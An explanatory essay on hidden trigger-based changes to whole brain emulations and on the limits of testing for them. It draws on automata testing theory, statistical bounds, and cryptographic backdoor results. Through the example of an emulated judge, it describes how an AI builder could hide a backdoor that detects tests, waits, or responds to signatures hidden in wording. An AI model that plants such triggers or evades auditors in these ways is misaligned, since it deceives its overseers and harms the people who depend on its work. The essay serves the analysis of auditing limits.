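# Hidden conditional changes to emulated minds and the limits of testing for them

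## What is a hidden conditional change to an emulated mind?

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, built from a scan and designed to think and act as that person would. No one has yet emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's. Science fiction has long called the idea uploading. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the standard version of the engineering proposal, and later writers still use its definitions.

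A hidden conditional change is a change to an emulated person's values or choices that affects behaviour only when a particular condition, called the trigger, is met. The trigger could be a phrase, a date, a kind of situation or a coded signal. Machine-learning researchers call the same thing in an AI model a backdoor, and they plant backdoors in models to study them. An emulation with such a change would answer every questionnaire as the biological original would and keep the original's friends, but would behave differently when the trigger occurred.

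### How an emulation would be built

Sandberg and Bostrom separate emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the inner causes. They put this in symbols. The brain has a state x, which changes by a rule f under inputs I, and its outputs O come from that state by a function g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

The computer model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. It simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, from the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f once the two sets of states are matched. No model of a brain could strictly meet this standard, because brains are very probably chaotic and tiny differences at the start grow. They suggest a softer standard, that the model's error should stay below the brain's own noise.

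*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey of the field, illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

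Emulating a brain takes four steps. First, technicians chemically preserve the dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices, usually with an electron microscope. This scan destroys the brain. Second, in reconstruction, software aligns the images, traces each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. Third, the builder sets the parameters for how strongly and how fast each part responds. The images show the wiring but reveal little about these parameters, so the builder fits them to recordings of live activity or, where none exist, guesses them from the shape and size of the parts. Fourth, a simulator, an ordinary computer program, advances the whole network in small steps of time and connects it to a simulated or robotic body.

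Nothing in this list requires knowing how a brain arrives at a preference. Sandberg and Bostrom regard this as one of the attractions of the approach, because a database of parts and a set of local rules should be enough, though the builders may not understand the behaviour that emerges. They add that some understanding of low-level function is unavoidable, if only to know which data matter. Even human builders could therefore end up with a working person on a computer whose mind they cannot read.

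Humans are unlikely to do most of the building in any case. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a person needs about 40 hours to correct the traced local axon of one mouse pyramidal cell, which is among the hardest cells to trace. A human brain has some 80 billion neurons, so at that rate the corrections would take around 1.6 billion working years. The AI system PATHFINDER reportedly raised the throughput of this work 84-fold, which would still leave 19 million working years. Software will have to do nearly all of this work, and fit the parameters too. Sandberg and Bostrom already listed among their milestones an automated pipeline that turns tissue into a running model without major human intervention.

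The rest of the argument depends on a further assumption that one AI system, the builder, runs the whole process by methods people cannot follow. Given the labour figures, people would be tempted to accept such a builder if they had one.

### What people have proposed for checking emulations

Sandberg and Bostrom arrange their success criteria in levels. The lowest levels are data: a parts list, a complete scan, and a database that combines them. The next levels are working models. A "functional" emulation shows brain-like activity such as sleep and waking states; a "species generic" one has the full range of human behaviour and learning; an "individual" one has activity more like that of the original brain than like that of any other. They set aside the top three criteria as poorly understood: filling the person's social role, having the person's experiences, and being the same person. At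 the limit, an emulation that fills the social role would pass a personalized Turing test, in which people who know the original cannot tell whether a reply came from the original or the emulation.

An emulation counts as an emulation of a particular person if it is more like that person's brain than like any other brain. This criterion is lenient, because a copy with one altered disposition would still be far more like that person than like anybody else.

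More recent proposals focus on measurement. ZAPBench, the most developed benchmark that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, gives a model ten seconds of recorded brain activity from a larval zebrafish and has it predict the next thirty. The score is the average error across more than 70,000 neurons. They also discuss an "embodied Turing test", in which a virtual animal must behave like the real one in new surroundings, and they recommend a suite that combines activity prediction, behaviour, and experiments that switch particular neurons on or off. Their survey does not cover the preservation of personality. Average error over ordinary recordings is also poorly suited to detecting hidden conditional changes, because a fault confined to one rare brain state would barely increase it.

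*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) comes closest to proposing a test of a person. Linssen and Koene work at the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation research. Their test battery (a fixed, finite set of questionnaires, tasks and observed situations for comparing the emulation with the original) has two parts. The first measures the network, including its firing rates, intervals between spikes, correlations between neurons, repeated spike patterns, and responses to outside stimuli. The second tests cognition and behaviour, and includes memory tasks, card-sorting and planning puzzles, tests of language, motor skill and social understanding, questions about private memories, and aptitude tests in the person's own profession. The emulation should match the original rather than score highly, so if the original had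 dyslexia, the emulation should have it too.

They call even a comprehensive battery "necessary, but not sufficient", for reasons unrelated to deceit. No standard battery exists, nobody knows what score should count as adequate, and researchers cannot yet decode what most spiking activity means. They also expect people's personality, desires and goals to change after uploading, simply because leaving one's body behind is a major life event, so they suggest testing immediately, before those changes complicate the comparison. Early testing helps with that problem, but a change that stays inactive until triggered would be as hard to detect on the first day as later.

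All these proposals address unintentional failures, such as bad data, a crude model or too little computing power, but none deals with a builder that knows the tests and aims to pass them.

### The emulated judge

Suppose a country's courts are short of judges, and a respected commercial judge agrees to have her brain scanned after her death. An AI system builds the emulation, which then hears cases. The emulation decides them as she would have, except in cases that affect the AI system's interests, such as a claim for damages against the company that runs the system or a dispute over whether a regulator may inspect the system. In those cases, it favors the AI system but still writes its opinions in her usual style.

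Three things could be wrong with an emulated judge, and they call for different responses.

An accidental error is a failure of copying. Linssen and Koene note that reconstruction software missed synapses in a fruit-fly larva, and that similar gaps in a person might erase or distort memories. The emulated judge might forget a line of precedent, though nobody chose which one. Ordinary testing has a fair chance of finding such an error, roughly in proportion to how much of her work it affects.

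An open change of values shows in ordinary behaviour, whether or not the builder admits it. If the emulation were more lenient with large companies in every kind of case, her old colleagues would notice within a month, and a comparison with her past rulings would confirm it.

Neither colleagues nor past rulings help to detect a hidden conditional change. The altered emulation decides as a faithful one would in every case without the trigger, and differently in at least some cases with it. How often this matters depends on the trigger rate, the share of situations in which the trigger is present, which can differ enormously between testing and use. Most of the judge's career may have passed before the builder existed, and a test on her rulings from those years would have a trigger rate of zero. Ten years later, with the builder's owners in every sector of the economy, the rate in her court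 might be one case in twenty. Because the scan destroyed her brain, nobody can ask her about a new kind of dispute, so the only answers available for comparison are those collected while she was alive.

Interrogation is not much help either. Linssen and Koene mention that test designers can catch people who exaggerate, answer carelessly or pretend to be better than they are. Those methods detect a gap between what people report and what they do or believe. If the change alters how the emulated judge weighs a certain kind of evidence, she will sincerely deny any bias and would pass a lie detector test.

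### Where the change could sit

The construction process offers four places.

The connection strengths are the most obvious place to make such a change. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a human brain has about 10^15 connections, and the builder assigns a value to each. Zanichelli and colleagues note that different parameter settings in neuron models can give similar outputs, with no sign of which is biologically correct. A builder could therefore choose deliberately among settings that fit the data equally well. Small causes can also have visible effects. Sandberg and Bostrom cite work in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions.

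The neuron model is the set of equations for how a cell of a given type responds. Every cell of that type uses the same equations, so one edit affects cells throughout the brain. Linssen and Koene observe that an operator could easily replace all neurons of a type with another variant from a library, one brain region at a time, while the emulation runs. They have upgrades and savings in mind, but the same method would let someone swap in a variant that behaves normally until it receives a certain pattern of input.

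The change could be in the simulator software and leave no trace in the brain data. A few lines of code could detect a pattern of activity and respond by slightly altering how certain cells fire. An auditor is anyone who inspects the system without knowing whether it was altered. An auditor who compared every synapse in the database with the scan would find no sign of the change.

The input and output channels connect the brain model to the world. A change there might drop a paragraph from a brief before the emulated judge reads it, or alter a sentence of her ruling after she writes it. Her mind would be intact, but the court would still get the wrong decision. In the equations above, such a change alters I or G but not F, while a change in any of the other three places alters F in the states the trigger brings about.

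These four places matter because different checks cover different ones. A black-box test uses only a system's inputs and outputs. It covers all four places in principle, but only for the inputs the tester tries. A process check gives evidence about how the emulation was built. For example, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest running the reconstruction software on "phantom" datasets of artificial tissue whose true wiring is known. Structural inspection examines or compares the internal parts of the finished emulation. Linssen and Koene's network measures fall between black-box tests and structural inspection, because they measure internal activity but only what the chosen stimuli produce. If the original is human, there is almost no single-cell data to compare that activity with, since researchers have recorded single human neurons only in clinical settings and in very small volumes.

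### The argument

1. An AI system builds the emulation, and people cannot follow its work in detail.
2. The builder is able to add a change that takes effect only when a trigger is present.
3. The test battery is finite, and the builder can choose a trigger that no item in it contains.
4. Without the trigger, the altered emulation does what a faithful one would do, and so passes every item that a faithful one would pass.
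5. A pass is therefore as likely from an altered emulation as from a faithful one, and does nothing to tell them apart.
6. Anyone who wants to rule the change out needs something else: process checks, structural inspection, or a way to remove or contain the change without finding it.

Step 5 follows from the earlier steps, so any objection must be to a premise. Few would dispute that no finite list covers every case a judge may meet, though a builder that had to guess the items would run some risk of guessing badly.

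The premise most open to doubt is that the builder can make the change at all. It is easy to grant for the simulator and the channels, because they are ordinary software, which can contain an instruction that waits for a condition. It is harder to grant for connection strengths. Emulation was appealing because it could copy a brain without anyone understanding it, but altering one disposition while leaving the others alone seems to require that understanding. The fitting step might offer a way round this. Modellers already adjust parameters by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections to reduce the mismatch between the model and a target. A builder with enough computing power could change the target to the judge's normal behaviour in all but the triggering cases, and would not need to know which synapses did what. Nobody has done this with a model of a whole brain, and it is uncertain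 whether it would work.

### Would a hostile builder bother?

If a hostile superhuman AI system can act freely, the fidelity of its emulations is a minor worry. The scenario seems too elaborate for such a system, which could break into computers, manipulate officials or make itself indispensable, and would hardly need to corrupt a commercial judge one case at a time.

But the objection assumes hostility, great power and freedom to act all at once, and a hidden change needs none of the three. A builder with a slight bias and no plan could cause one. When several settings match the scan equally well, the builder must choose between them, and it uses its own estimate of what the judge would have done. If its training has left that estimate a little too favourable to its makers, the error will appear only in cases about its makers. The result is a conditional change that nobody designed. Yudkowsky,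 in *Faithful simulation*, raises a close worry in passing, about an AI whose tiny systematic skew in modelling serotonin turns an uploaded person into a psychopath, though psychopathy would be noticeable.

Alternatively, the builder's owners might order the change to win their lawsuits, with the builder acting as an obedient tool. They cannot take over a country and may not want to. Altering an emulation would be safer for them than bribing a human judge, who may one day talk, because the emulation has nothing to confess. Courts can also copy an emulation and run it in a hundred courtrooms, so a single alteration would affect them all. The owners have money and lawyers, and they would probably know which tests the courts require before accepting an emulation, because the courts would have to tell their suppliers.

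## Why can no finite set of tests rule it out?

Edward Moore's *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) examines how much an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. The machine has a finite number of internal states, and each input moves it from one state to another. Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify such a machine, because some other machine would give the same results in that experiment but behave differently in one that hasn't been run. This holds even if the experimenter has many identical copies of the machine. The theorem applies to an emulation because an emulation is a program on a computer with finite memory.

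### A machine that passes and then differs

A box with one button and one lamp shows why no finite set of tests can rule out a hidden conditional change. Suppose the lamp should never light, and it stays dark when an auditor presses the button five times. The box may have a single state and never light its lamp. But a box with six states could count the presses and light its lamp on the sixth, and the first five results would be the same. A sixth press would distinguish these two boxes, but it would not rule out a seven-state box that lights its lamp on the seventh.

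The same construction works on any machine. Suppose a machine has n states and the longest test in the record had k inputs. A copy of the machine with a counter attached can behave like the original for k inputs and give a different output on the next one. The copy needs at most n(k + 1) states, and its outputs match the entire record.

For the emulated judge, the counter would be a clock or a tally of cases. If the court tests her for six months, the results can't rule out a change that begins in her second year on the bench.

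Failing a test is therefore much stronger evidence than passing one. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a version of this for a gatekeeper who may read a program's code as well as run it. Watching a program will eventually catch any violation, but no method can certify every safe program. One of the paper's examples is a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture says that no such number exists, which mathematicians believe but have not proved. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. It passes every test that stops after a fixed number of steps, but nobody can currently certify it.

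That still allows a gatekeeper to clear particular programs, and a time limit makes the problem solvable in principle, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the time is up. But Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is always right must take nearly the whole time limit on some programs. The equivalent for a judge with a twenty-year appointment would be a test lasting nearly twenty years, which is too long to help decide whether to appoint her.

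### If the number of states has a known limit

An auditor who knows that the one-button box has at most six states can learn in six presses whether the lamp will ever light. By then the box has been in every state it can reach, so if the lamp has stayed dark, it always will.

Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow in 1978 independently found a general method of this kind, now known as the W-method. The auditor starts from a specification, a complete table of how a correct machine with n states behaves, and assumes that the machine under test has at most m states. The auditor then drives the machine to each state in the specification, tries every sequence of up to m − n + 1 inputs from there, and applies further inputs to identify the state the machine has reached. Under that assumption, a machine that passes every test is certain to behave as specified for every possible input.

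The difficulty is the number of tests. With p different inputs, the W-method needs up to

n² × p^(m − n + 1)

tests, a bound that *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021) gives as well known. The number of extra states, m − n, sits in the exponent. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes the step that causes this as unavoidable, and a combination lock shows the reason.

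If the single button is replaced with a keypad of ten digits and the lamp should still never light, the specification has one state. An altered box lights its lamp only after someone enters 7, 2, 9, 4 in that order. It needs four states to track how much of the code has been entered, three more than the specification, so the formula gives 10^4, or 10,000 tests, which is also the number of four-digit codes. Each code corresponds to a different altered box that only that code exposes, so an auditor who skips a code cannot rule out the corresponding box. With a twenty-digit code, the number of tests is 10^20, and running them at a million codes a second would take about three million years.

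A legal brief could carry the trigger by citing four particular precedents in a particular order. With 10,000 precedents to choose from, there are about 10^16 possible sequences, and an auditor who submitted one brief a second would need more than 300 million years to try them all.

The number of states an emulated brain can have is limited, because the computer's memory is finite, but the limit is far too large for auditors to use. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10^15 connections, at a single bit each, already allows 2^(10^15) states, a number with some 300 trillion digits. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) argues that there is typically no sensible way to keep the limit on states small for a black box, since each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. Adding one variable to a machine with n states can create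 n extra states, and the exponent in the formula counts extra states. A one-bit flag in the simulator could therefore put that 300-trillion-digit number in the exponent.

The method also requires the specification, and nobody has a table of the judge's states and responses.

Researchers have known about the exponential growth since at least 1964, when Hennie wrote that further work was needed before it would be practical to test machines whose number of states might increase appreciably. The 2024 paper defines broader classes of faulty machine for auditors to test against, including some with exponentially many extra states. Choosing such a class still means assuming something about how the faulty machine differs from the correct one. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) defines a set of tests as complete only relative to a stated set of machines. Engineers can often defend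 such an assumption when the faults are honest mistakes, but a builder that wants to hide a change has good reason to make one that violates it.

### Block's lookup table

Block's 1981 philosophy paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that could pass for a particular person in a typed conversation of any fixed length without thinking, and that has, by his account, "the intelligence of a toaster". For an hour-long conversation, programmers list every conversation that two people could type in that time, keep those in which one party talks sense throughout, and store them. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine looks up a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the questioner replies, it looks up one that begins with all three lines so far, and it continues this way until the hour ends. Block thinks the programmers would need a definite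 personality in mind to be convincing, and suggests his Aunt Bertha, so the machine answers as she might.

Nobody could build Block's machine from ordinary materials. He estimates that there are about 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against the view that intelligence is just the ability to give sensible answers. That is a fair reply in philosophy, but a court about to appoint an emulation wants to know what someone could actually build.

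But an altered emulation gets the same result without the table. The table is enormous because it has to stand in for an entire mind. An emulation already answers as the original would, so the builder adds only the exception. Even a small addition can require many tests, as with the four-digit lock, which had three extra states and required 10,000.

Block considers the objection that his test should have had a random length, so that the programmers could not know how much conversation to store. He answers that people have an upper limit too, since they die. When testing an altered emulation, a random length might help the test outlast a trigger that only counts days or cases, but it would not help with a trigger that depends on who the parties are.

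Block later imagines a machine that works out what a person would say by computing the changes in all their neurons. This is close to an emulation, and he includes it among devices that arguably have no intelligence. A court worried about hidden changes doesn't need to decide whether emulations have minds, since a faithful emulation and an altered one have the same claim to a mind.

### How many random tests would be enough?

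Most people would settle for less than logical certainty. Suppose an auditor tests the emulated judge on cases drawn at random, and let e be the trigger rate in those tests. Each test misses the trigger with probability 1 − e. If the draws are independent, the probability that all m of them miss it is

(1 − e)^m

To find the highest trigger rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this probability to 5% and solve for e. Taking logarithms gives m × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, and so

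e ≈ 3/m

After m clean tests, an auditor can claim with 95% confidence that the trigger rate is below 3/m, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the rate were 3/m or higher, all m tests would come out clean less than 5% of the time. The 95% therefore describes the reliability of the method, not the probability that the emulation is faithful.

| Trigger rate in tests | Chance that 240 random tests all miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of meeting it |
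|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | about 1 in 220,000 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 79% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.98% | about 3 million |

By the rule of three, 240 clean tests put an upper limit of 3/240, or 1.25%, on the trigger rate. At that rate, a judge who hears 400 cases a year could still decide five of them wrongly, and a hundred copies of her could decide 500 wrongly. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every bad ruling. If the auditor notices only half of them, it takes twice as many tests to establish the same limit.

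Passing every test is only weak evidence against a rare trigger. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the emulation has a hidden change that one in a thousand random tests would trigger. An emulation with that change would pass 240 random tests 79% of the time, while a faithful one would always pass. If the emulation passes all 240, the auditor's estimate should fall only from 10% to about 8%.

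The table is also somewhat reassuring. A trigger that appears in one case in a million would come up about once in 25 years across a hundred courtrooms that each hear 400 cases a year. If triggers were equally common in tests and in life, those rare enough to escape a decent set of tests would mostly be too rare to matter, except where one decision could do enormous harm. The worry about testing therefore depends heavily on triggers appearing at different rates in tests and in life.

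### What a questionnaire earns

The rule of three applies only when the auditor draws the tests independently and at random from the situations in which the emulated judge will act. Questionnaire items are not drawn this way. Some widely used personality questionnaires have 240 items, and even if she answers all of them as the original did, the auditor cannot use the rule to claim a bound of 1.25%.

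Many questionnaire items probe the same trait in different words, so 240 items cover far fewer than 240 independent situations. Every item also asks a person to read a statement about something like tidiness or temper and mark how far they agree, which a judge does not do during a hearing. Most importantly, the list is fixed and the builder can obtain it. A change triggered by anything not on the list has a trigger rate of zero in the test and almost one in ordinary life, so the auditor would learn nothing more about it by repeating the questionnaire, even a thousand times.

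Auditors could do better by waiting until the builder had finished and then drawing tests at random from a large pool of realistic cases. The bound would then hold, but only for cases like those in the pool. The pool would also need an answer key, which only the original could have supplied. She would have had to decide thousands of hypothetical cases during her lifetime, and the court would have had to keep her answers sealed.

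Even with a sealed pool of cases, testing an emulation has a problem that testing a bridge does not, because the builder works from a scan of a brain that has already thought about those cases. If the emulation remembers them, the builder could make the change take effect only when a case feels unfamiliar. Giving the judge a very large number of cases, years before the scan, would weaken this feeling of familiarity, but recognition can outlast the ability to recall details.

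### Srivastava's bounds

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) distinguishes how often a trigger appears in tests from how often it appears in use. In its example, the makers of a self-driving car test it mostly on clear roads and rarely in snow, then sell it to someone in a snowy region who drives through snow on nearly every trip.

Write e for the rate in tests, as before, and d for the rate in life. Let L be the difference in average harm between situations with the trigger and situations without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. A passive auditor draws m random tests, looks at the outputs, and estimates how much harm the system will do in use. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation, the average error on the worse of two possible systems is at least

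(d × L / 4) × (1 − e)^m

The proof compares a safe system with an altered one. Their outputs are the same unless a test contains the trigger, and with probability (1 − e)^m none of the m tests does. In that case the auditor gets identical results from both systems, but their true risks differ by at least d × L, so any single risk estimate must be wrong for at least one of them.

Suppose the trigger appears in one test in 10,000 but in one real case in twenty, and that every triggered case goes wrong. With 240 tests, the lower bound on the auditor's error is 0.05/4 × 0.976, or about 1.2 percentage points. The bound could be twice as high, because an auditor who cannot tell a risk of zero from a risk of 5% can do no better than to estimate 2.5%, which is off by 2.5 points in either case.

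An adaptive auditor chooses each question in the light of the earlier answers, as a good cross-examiner would, and may ask anything. Srivastava's lower bound for this auditor is

(e × L / 4) × (1 − m × e)

To prove this, Srivastava scatters the trigger over all possible inputs by a random rule, so every question has the same chance e of hitting it and choosing questions cleverly doesn't help. But this also makes the trigger as rare in life as in tests, on average, so the bound is tiny, about 0.002 percentage points with the same numbers as above. Srivastava acknowledges this limitation. To make a trigger that is common in life but out of an adaptive auditor's reach, he uses cryptography and a secret that only those who set off the trigger have.

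Without such a secret, his theorems leave an imaginative auditor a real chance of finding the change. If the emulated judge favours the builder's owners whenever they are a party, an auditor who thinks to check for this can expose it with fifty mock lawsuits against them.

Srivastava's paper is a single-author preprint, and parts of it are rough. One proof contains an abandoned calculation, and an extension of the adaptive bound equals zero in the case where he says it matches the main theorem. But the two bounds given here rest on short, standard arguments that a reader can check. They concern the worst case and, as Srivastava notes, do not imply that typical trained models contain any such condition.

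### "This is not a test"

A builder that expects mock lawsuits can add a second condition, so that the change takes effect only if a case concerns the owners and is also real. Almost every case the emulated judge hears at work is real, so the second condition rarely blocks the change there. But no test case is real, so e, the trigger rate in testing, is zero by definition. The chance that m tests all miss the change, (1 − e)^m, is then 1 for every m, and three million tests are no more likely to find it than 240.

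The emulation or its simulator would have to detect whether it was in a test or a real court, and a real court offers plenty of evidence. An appeal court quotes the judge's reasoning back to her eighteen months later. A clerk mentions a conversation from last week. The same lawyers return with different clients, and the papers in one dispute run to 9,000 pages, which no examiner would have bothered to invent. A crude signal would be enough, such as a total of two hundred appeals that refer correctly to her earlier rulings.

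The builder can also choose a cautious condition. If it holds in only a third of real cases and never in a test, the owners lose some lawsuits they might have won but run no risk of exposure. Auditors have no room for error, because if they miss one signal, none of their tests will detect the change.

Auditors control everything the emulation sees and hears, so they could invent a year of court life, complete with appeals and returning lawyers, and run mock lawsuits inside it. This would defeat many triggers of this kind, but it would be expensive, and the auditors would not know which detail the builder had chosen to check. A trigger set to wait three years would also stay inactive throughout the simulated year.

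Alternatively, a panel of human judges could reconsider a random sample of her actual rulings. The relevant rate is then how often the change takes effect in her court. If that is one in twenty, a sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one affected ruling. The panel would still have to recognise it. Good judges regularly disagree, so one surprising ruling in 59, argued in her usual style, would look like ordinary disagreement. She would also already have been deciding real cases for some time.

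### Bridges and medicines

A natural objection is that the same limit applies to everything people rely on. No finite set of load tests proves that a bridge will carry the next lorry. If 3,000 patients take a new medicine in a trial and none suffers liver failure, then by the rule of three the true rate could still be one in a thousand, and doctors prescribe the medicine anyway. People accept finite evidence for bridges and medicines, so demanding more for an emulation seems unreasonable.

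The objection is correct about accidental errors. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs designed to defeat a checker, and concluded that the obstruction he had proved is "adversarial rather than typical". An emulation with missing synapses or badly fitted parameters is more like one of the random programs, so passing a varied set of tests is real evidence against a serious fault of that kind.

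Induction works for bridges because nobody places natural faults where the tests will miss them. A crack forms where the steel is under stress, whether or not an inspector will look there. Similarly, whether a drug damages a patient's liver does not depend on whether the trial is still running. The tested cases can therefore represent the untested ones if the sample is fair. If it is unfair, as with the car in the snow, testers can correct it by noticing what is missing and testing that too.

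The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in the 1950s to show how much conclusions from a finite set of observations depend on which hypotheses people take seriously. An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". Philosophers still argue about why the second hypothesis is better, but in practice nobody worries, because the way emeralds form has nothing to do with when someone examines them. "She decides fairly in every test and favours the builder's owners afterwards" has the same form as the grue hypothesis, but a builder that knows about the tests and gains from passing them could make it true.

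Manufacturers have hidden conditional behaviour in ordinary products. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised the official emissions test and ran the exhaust controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would not have revealed this. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

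Faults can also end up hidden from the tests without anyone intending it. Suppose the courts reject every emulation that fails the battery, and an honest builder keeps adjusting and resubmitting until one passes. The adjustments remove the faults that the battery can detect and leave the others alone. After enough rounds, most of the remaining faults are ones the tests miss. A slight bias towards the makers in an honestly built emulation is easier to detect. If nobody has tuned the emulation against lawsuits involving those makers, a few dozen mock ones have a good chance of revealing the bias.

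How much a pass should reassure an auditor therefore depends on what the auditor already believes about the builder, and the tests cannot supply that belief. Suppose that of a hundred emulations, ninety are faithful, nine have accidental errors and one has a hidden change designed to pass. The tests pass all the faithful ones and reject eight of the nine with errors, which is a good result by ordinary standards. One of the 92 that remain has the hidden change, so the chance that a given emulation has it has risen from 1% to about 1.1%.

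## Can a trigger be made impossible to find by searching?

An auditor who distrusts the builder will choose cases deliberately rather than at random. The auditor can stage mock lawsuits against the builder's owners, change one detail of a brief at a time, and follow up any ruling that looks odd. This kind of search works if the auditor can guess what sort of trigger to look for, or if cases that almost match the trigger have some effect that shows where to look next.

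Near misses often have an effect. The estimate of 300 million years to find a sequence of four precedents holds only if the emulated mind responds to three correct citations just as it would to none. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, trained language models to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained every one of a set of planted strings. He then ran an existing search program, Piccolo, on the models. Piccolo uses a model's internal numbers to work out which changes to a prompt make the response more likely, so it does not have to try every combination. For sets of up to eight strings, Piccolo found enough examples for a defender to reconstruct the rule. With ten strings, most runs failed. The search had a large advantage, though, because Kaneko specified which response to look for.

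Cryptography can remove the near misses altogether.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature is a string of digits, attached to a message, that shows who sent it. The signer generates two linked keys, keeps the signing key secret, and uses it to compute a signature for each message. Anyone with the verification key, which can be public, can check in a fraction of a second whether a signature matches a message, but cannot use that key to produce a signature. Because the signature depends on the whole message, a signature copied onto a different message fails the check.

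This asymmetry relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two prime numbers is a standard candidate. A schoolchild can multiply 7,919 by 104,729 on paper to get 829,348,951, but would need far longer to recover the two primes from that number. For primes of several hundred digits, no publicly known method could recover them on existing computers within a human lifetime.

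Phones use digital signatures to decide whether a software update really comes from the manufacturer. Cryptographers consider a signature scheme secure only if someone who has obtained valid signatures on many messages of their choosing still cannot forge one on a new message.

A signature check contains only the verification key, so someone who understands every line of its code still cannot produce a message it will accept. This differs from a combination lock, which anyone can take apart to learn the combination.

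### The bank and the loan classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses digital signatures to prove that searching for a trigger can be hopeless. In its example, a bank hires a company called Snoogle to train a program that approves or refuses loans based on the applicant's details and the amount requested. The bank tests the program on applications it has held back from Snoogle and finds it as accurate as Snoogle promised. But Snoogle has kept a way to turn any refusal into an approval, and it sells this as a "profile-cleaning" service. It tells customers how to change a few bits of their application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the program always approves the loan.

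The theorem is that if one-way functions exist, whoever trains a classifier, by any training method, can give it a backdoor that is undetectable in black-box tests and non-replicable, which means that seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. The altered classifier differs from the unaltered one only on inputs that contain a valid digital signature. An auditor who found such an input, however clever the search, would therefore have forged a signature, and cryptographers have been trying for decades to find a way to do that.

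The guarantee holds even if the auditor has the unaltered classifier for comparison, which the auditor of an emulation will never have. It also holds if the auditor chooses each question based on earlier answers. An auditor who reads the whole altered program may well see that it has a backdoor, but still cannot find an input that triggers it.

### What "efficient" and "undetectable" mean

The theorem covers only efficient auditors, meaning procedures whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the security parameter n, such as n² or n³. Here n is roughly the length of the key in bits. Trying every code takes about 2^n steps. With n = 100, n³ is one million, while 2^100 is about 10^30. A builder can therefore make the search impractically long by choosing a longer key, which makes checking signatures only modestly slower.

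To define undetectability, suppose someone hands the auditor a system without revealing whether it is altered, and the auditor has to answer "altered" or "clean". Let p₁ be the probability that the auditor answers "altered" when the system is altered, and p₀ the probability of the same answer when it is not. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient auditor, the gap

|p₁ − p₀|

is negligible, meaning that as n grows it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other fraction of this kind. An auditor who always answers "altered" catches every altered system, but the gap is zero because p₀ is also 1.

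Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a simpler backdoor that works like a password. A given input opens it by accident with probability 2^−n. For their example of n = 2,048, that is about 3 × 10^−617, so guessing is useless. But anyone who reads the program, or sees enough triggered inputs, can learn to open this backdoor too.

A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs gives an observer at most a negligible advantage in producing new ones. The definition compares an observer who has only the altered classifier with one who can also submit inputs of their choice and receive a triggered version of each. The comparison is needed because many classifiers have natural flaws, where a small change to an input flips the answer for no good reason, and anyone might find one by chance. Non-replicability does not stop anyone from resubmitting an old triggered input.

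### The judge and the signed brief

Suppose the builder's owners keep a signing key, and the builder has made the emulated judge favour any party whose brief contains a valid hidden signature. A long brief contains hundreds of choices that carry no legal meaning, such as "though" or "although", and those choices can encode the signature. Fifty mock lawsuits against the owners would not expose the judge, and neither would five million, because none of the mock briefs would contain a valid signature and she would decide every case as a faithful emulation would.

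Any auditor without the key will practically never set off the trigger in tests, however often the owners choose to set it off outside them.

The owners could also sell favourable rulings, as Snoogle sells approvals. A customer who buys one cannot adapt the brief to win a second dispute, because the signature fits only that brief. But if the customer falls out with the owners and gives the brief to an auditor, it will be more useful to the auditor than any search. The auditor can submit the brief unchanged to a copy of the judge, then submit it again with one "though" changed to "although". If the judge decides for opposite sides, it will be hard to think of an innocent explanation. The owners could prevent this by making each signature valid only for a particular date or case number, but the auditor could try to recreate those details.

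### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. Online banking depends on the same assumption, so an auditor would be unwise to count on it being false. The theorem describes how the difficulty of finding a trigger grows as keys get longer. It doesn't guarantee that the search will be hard if the builder uses a short key or a badly designed signature scheme.

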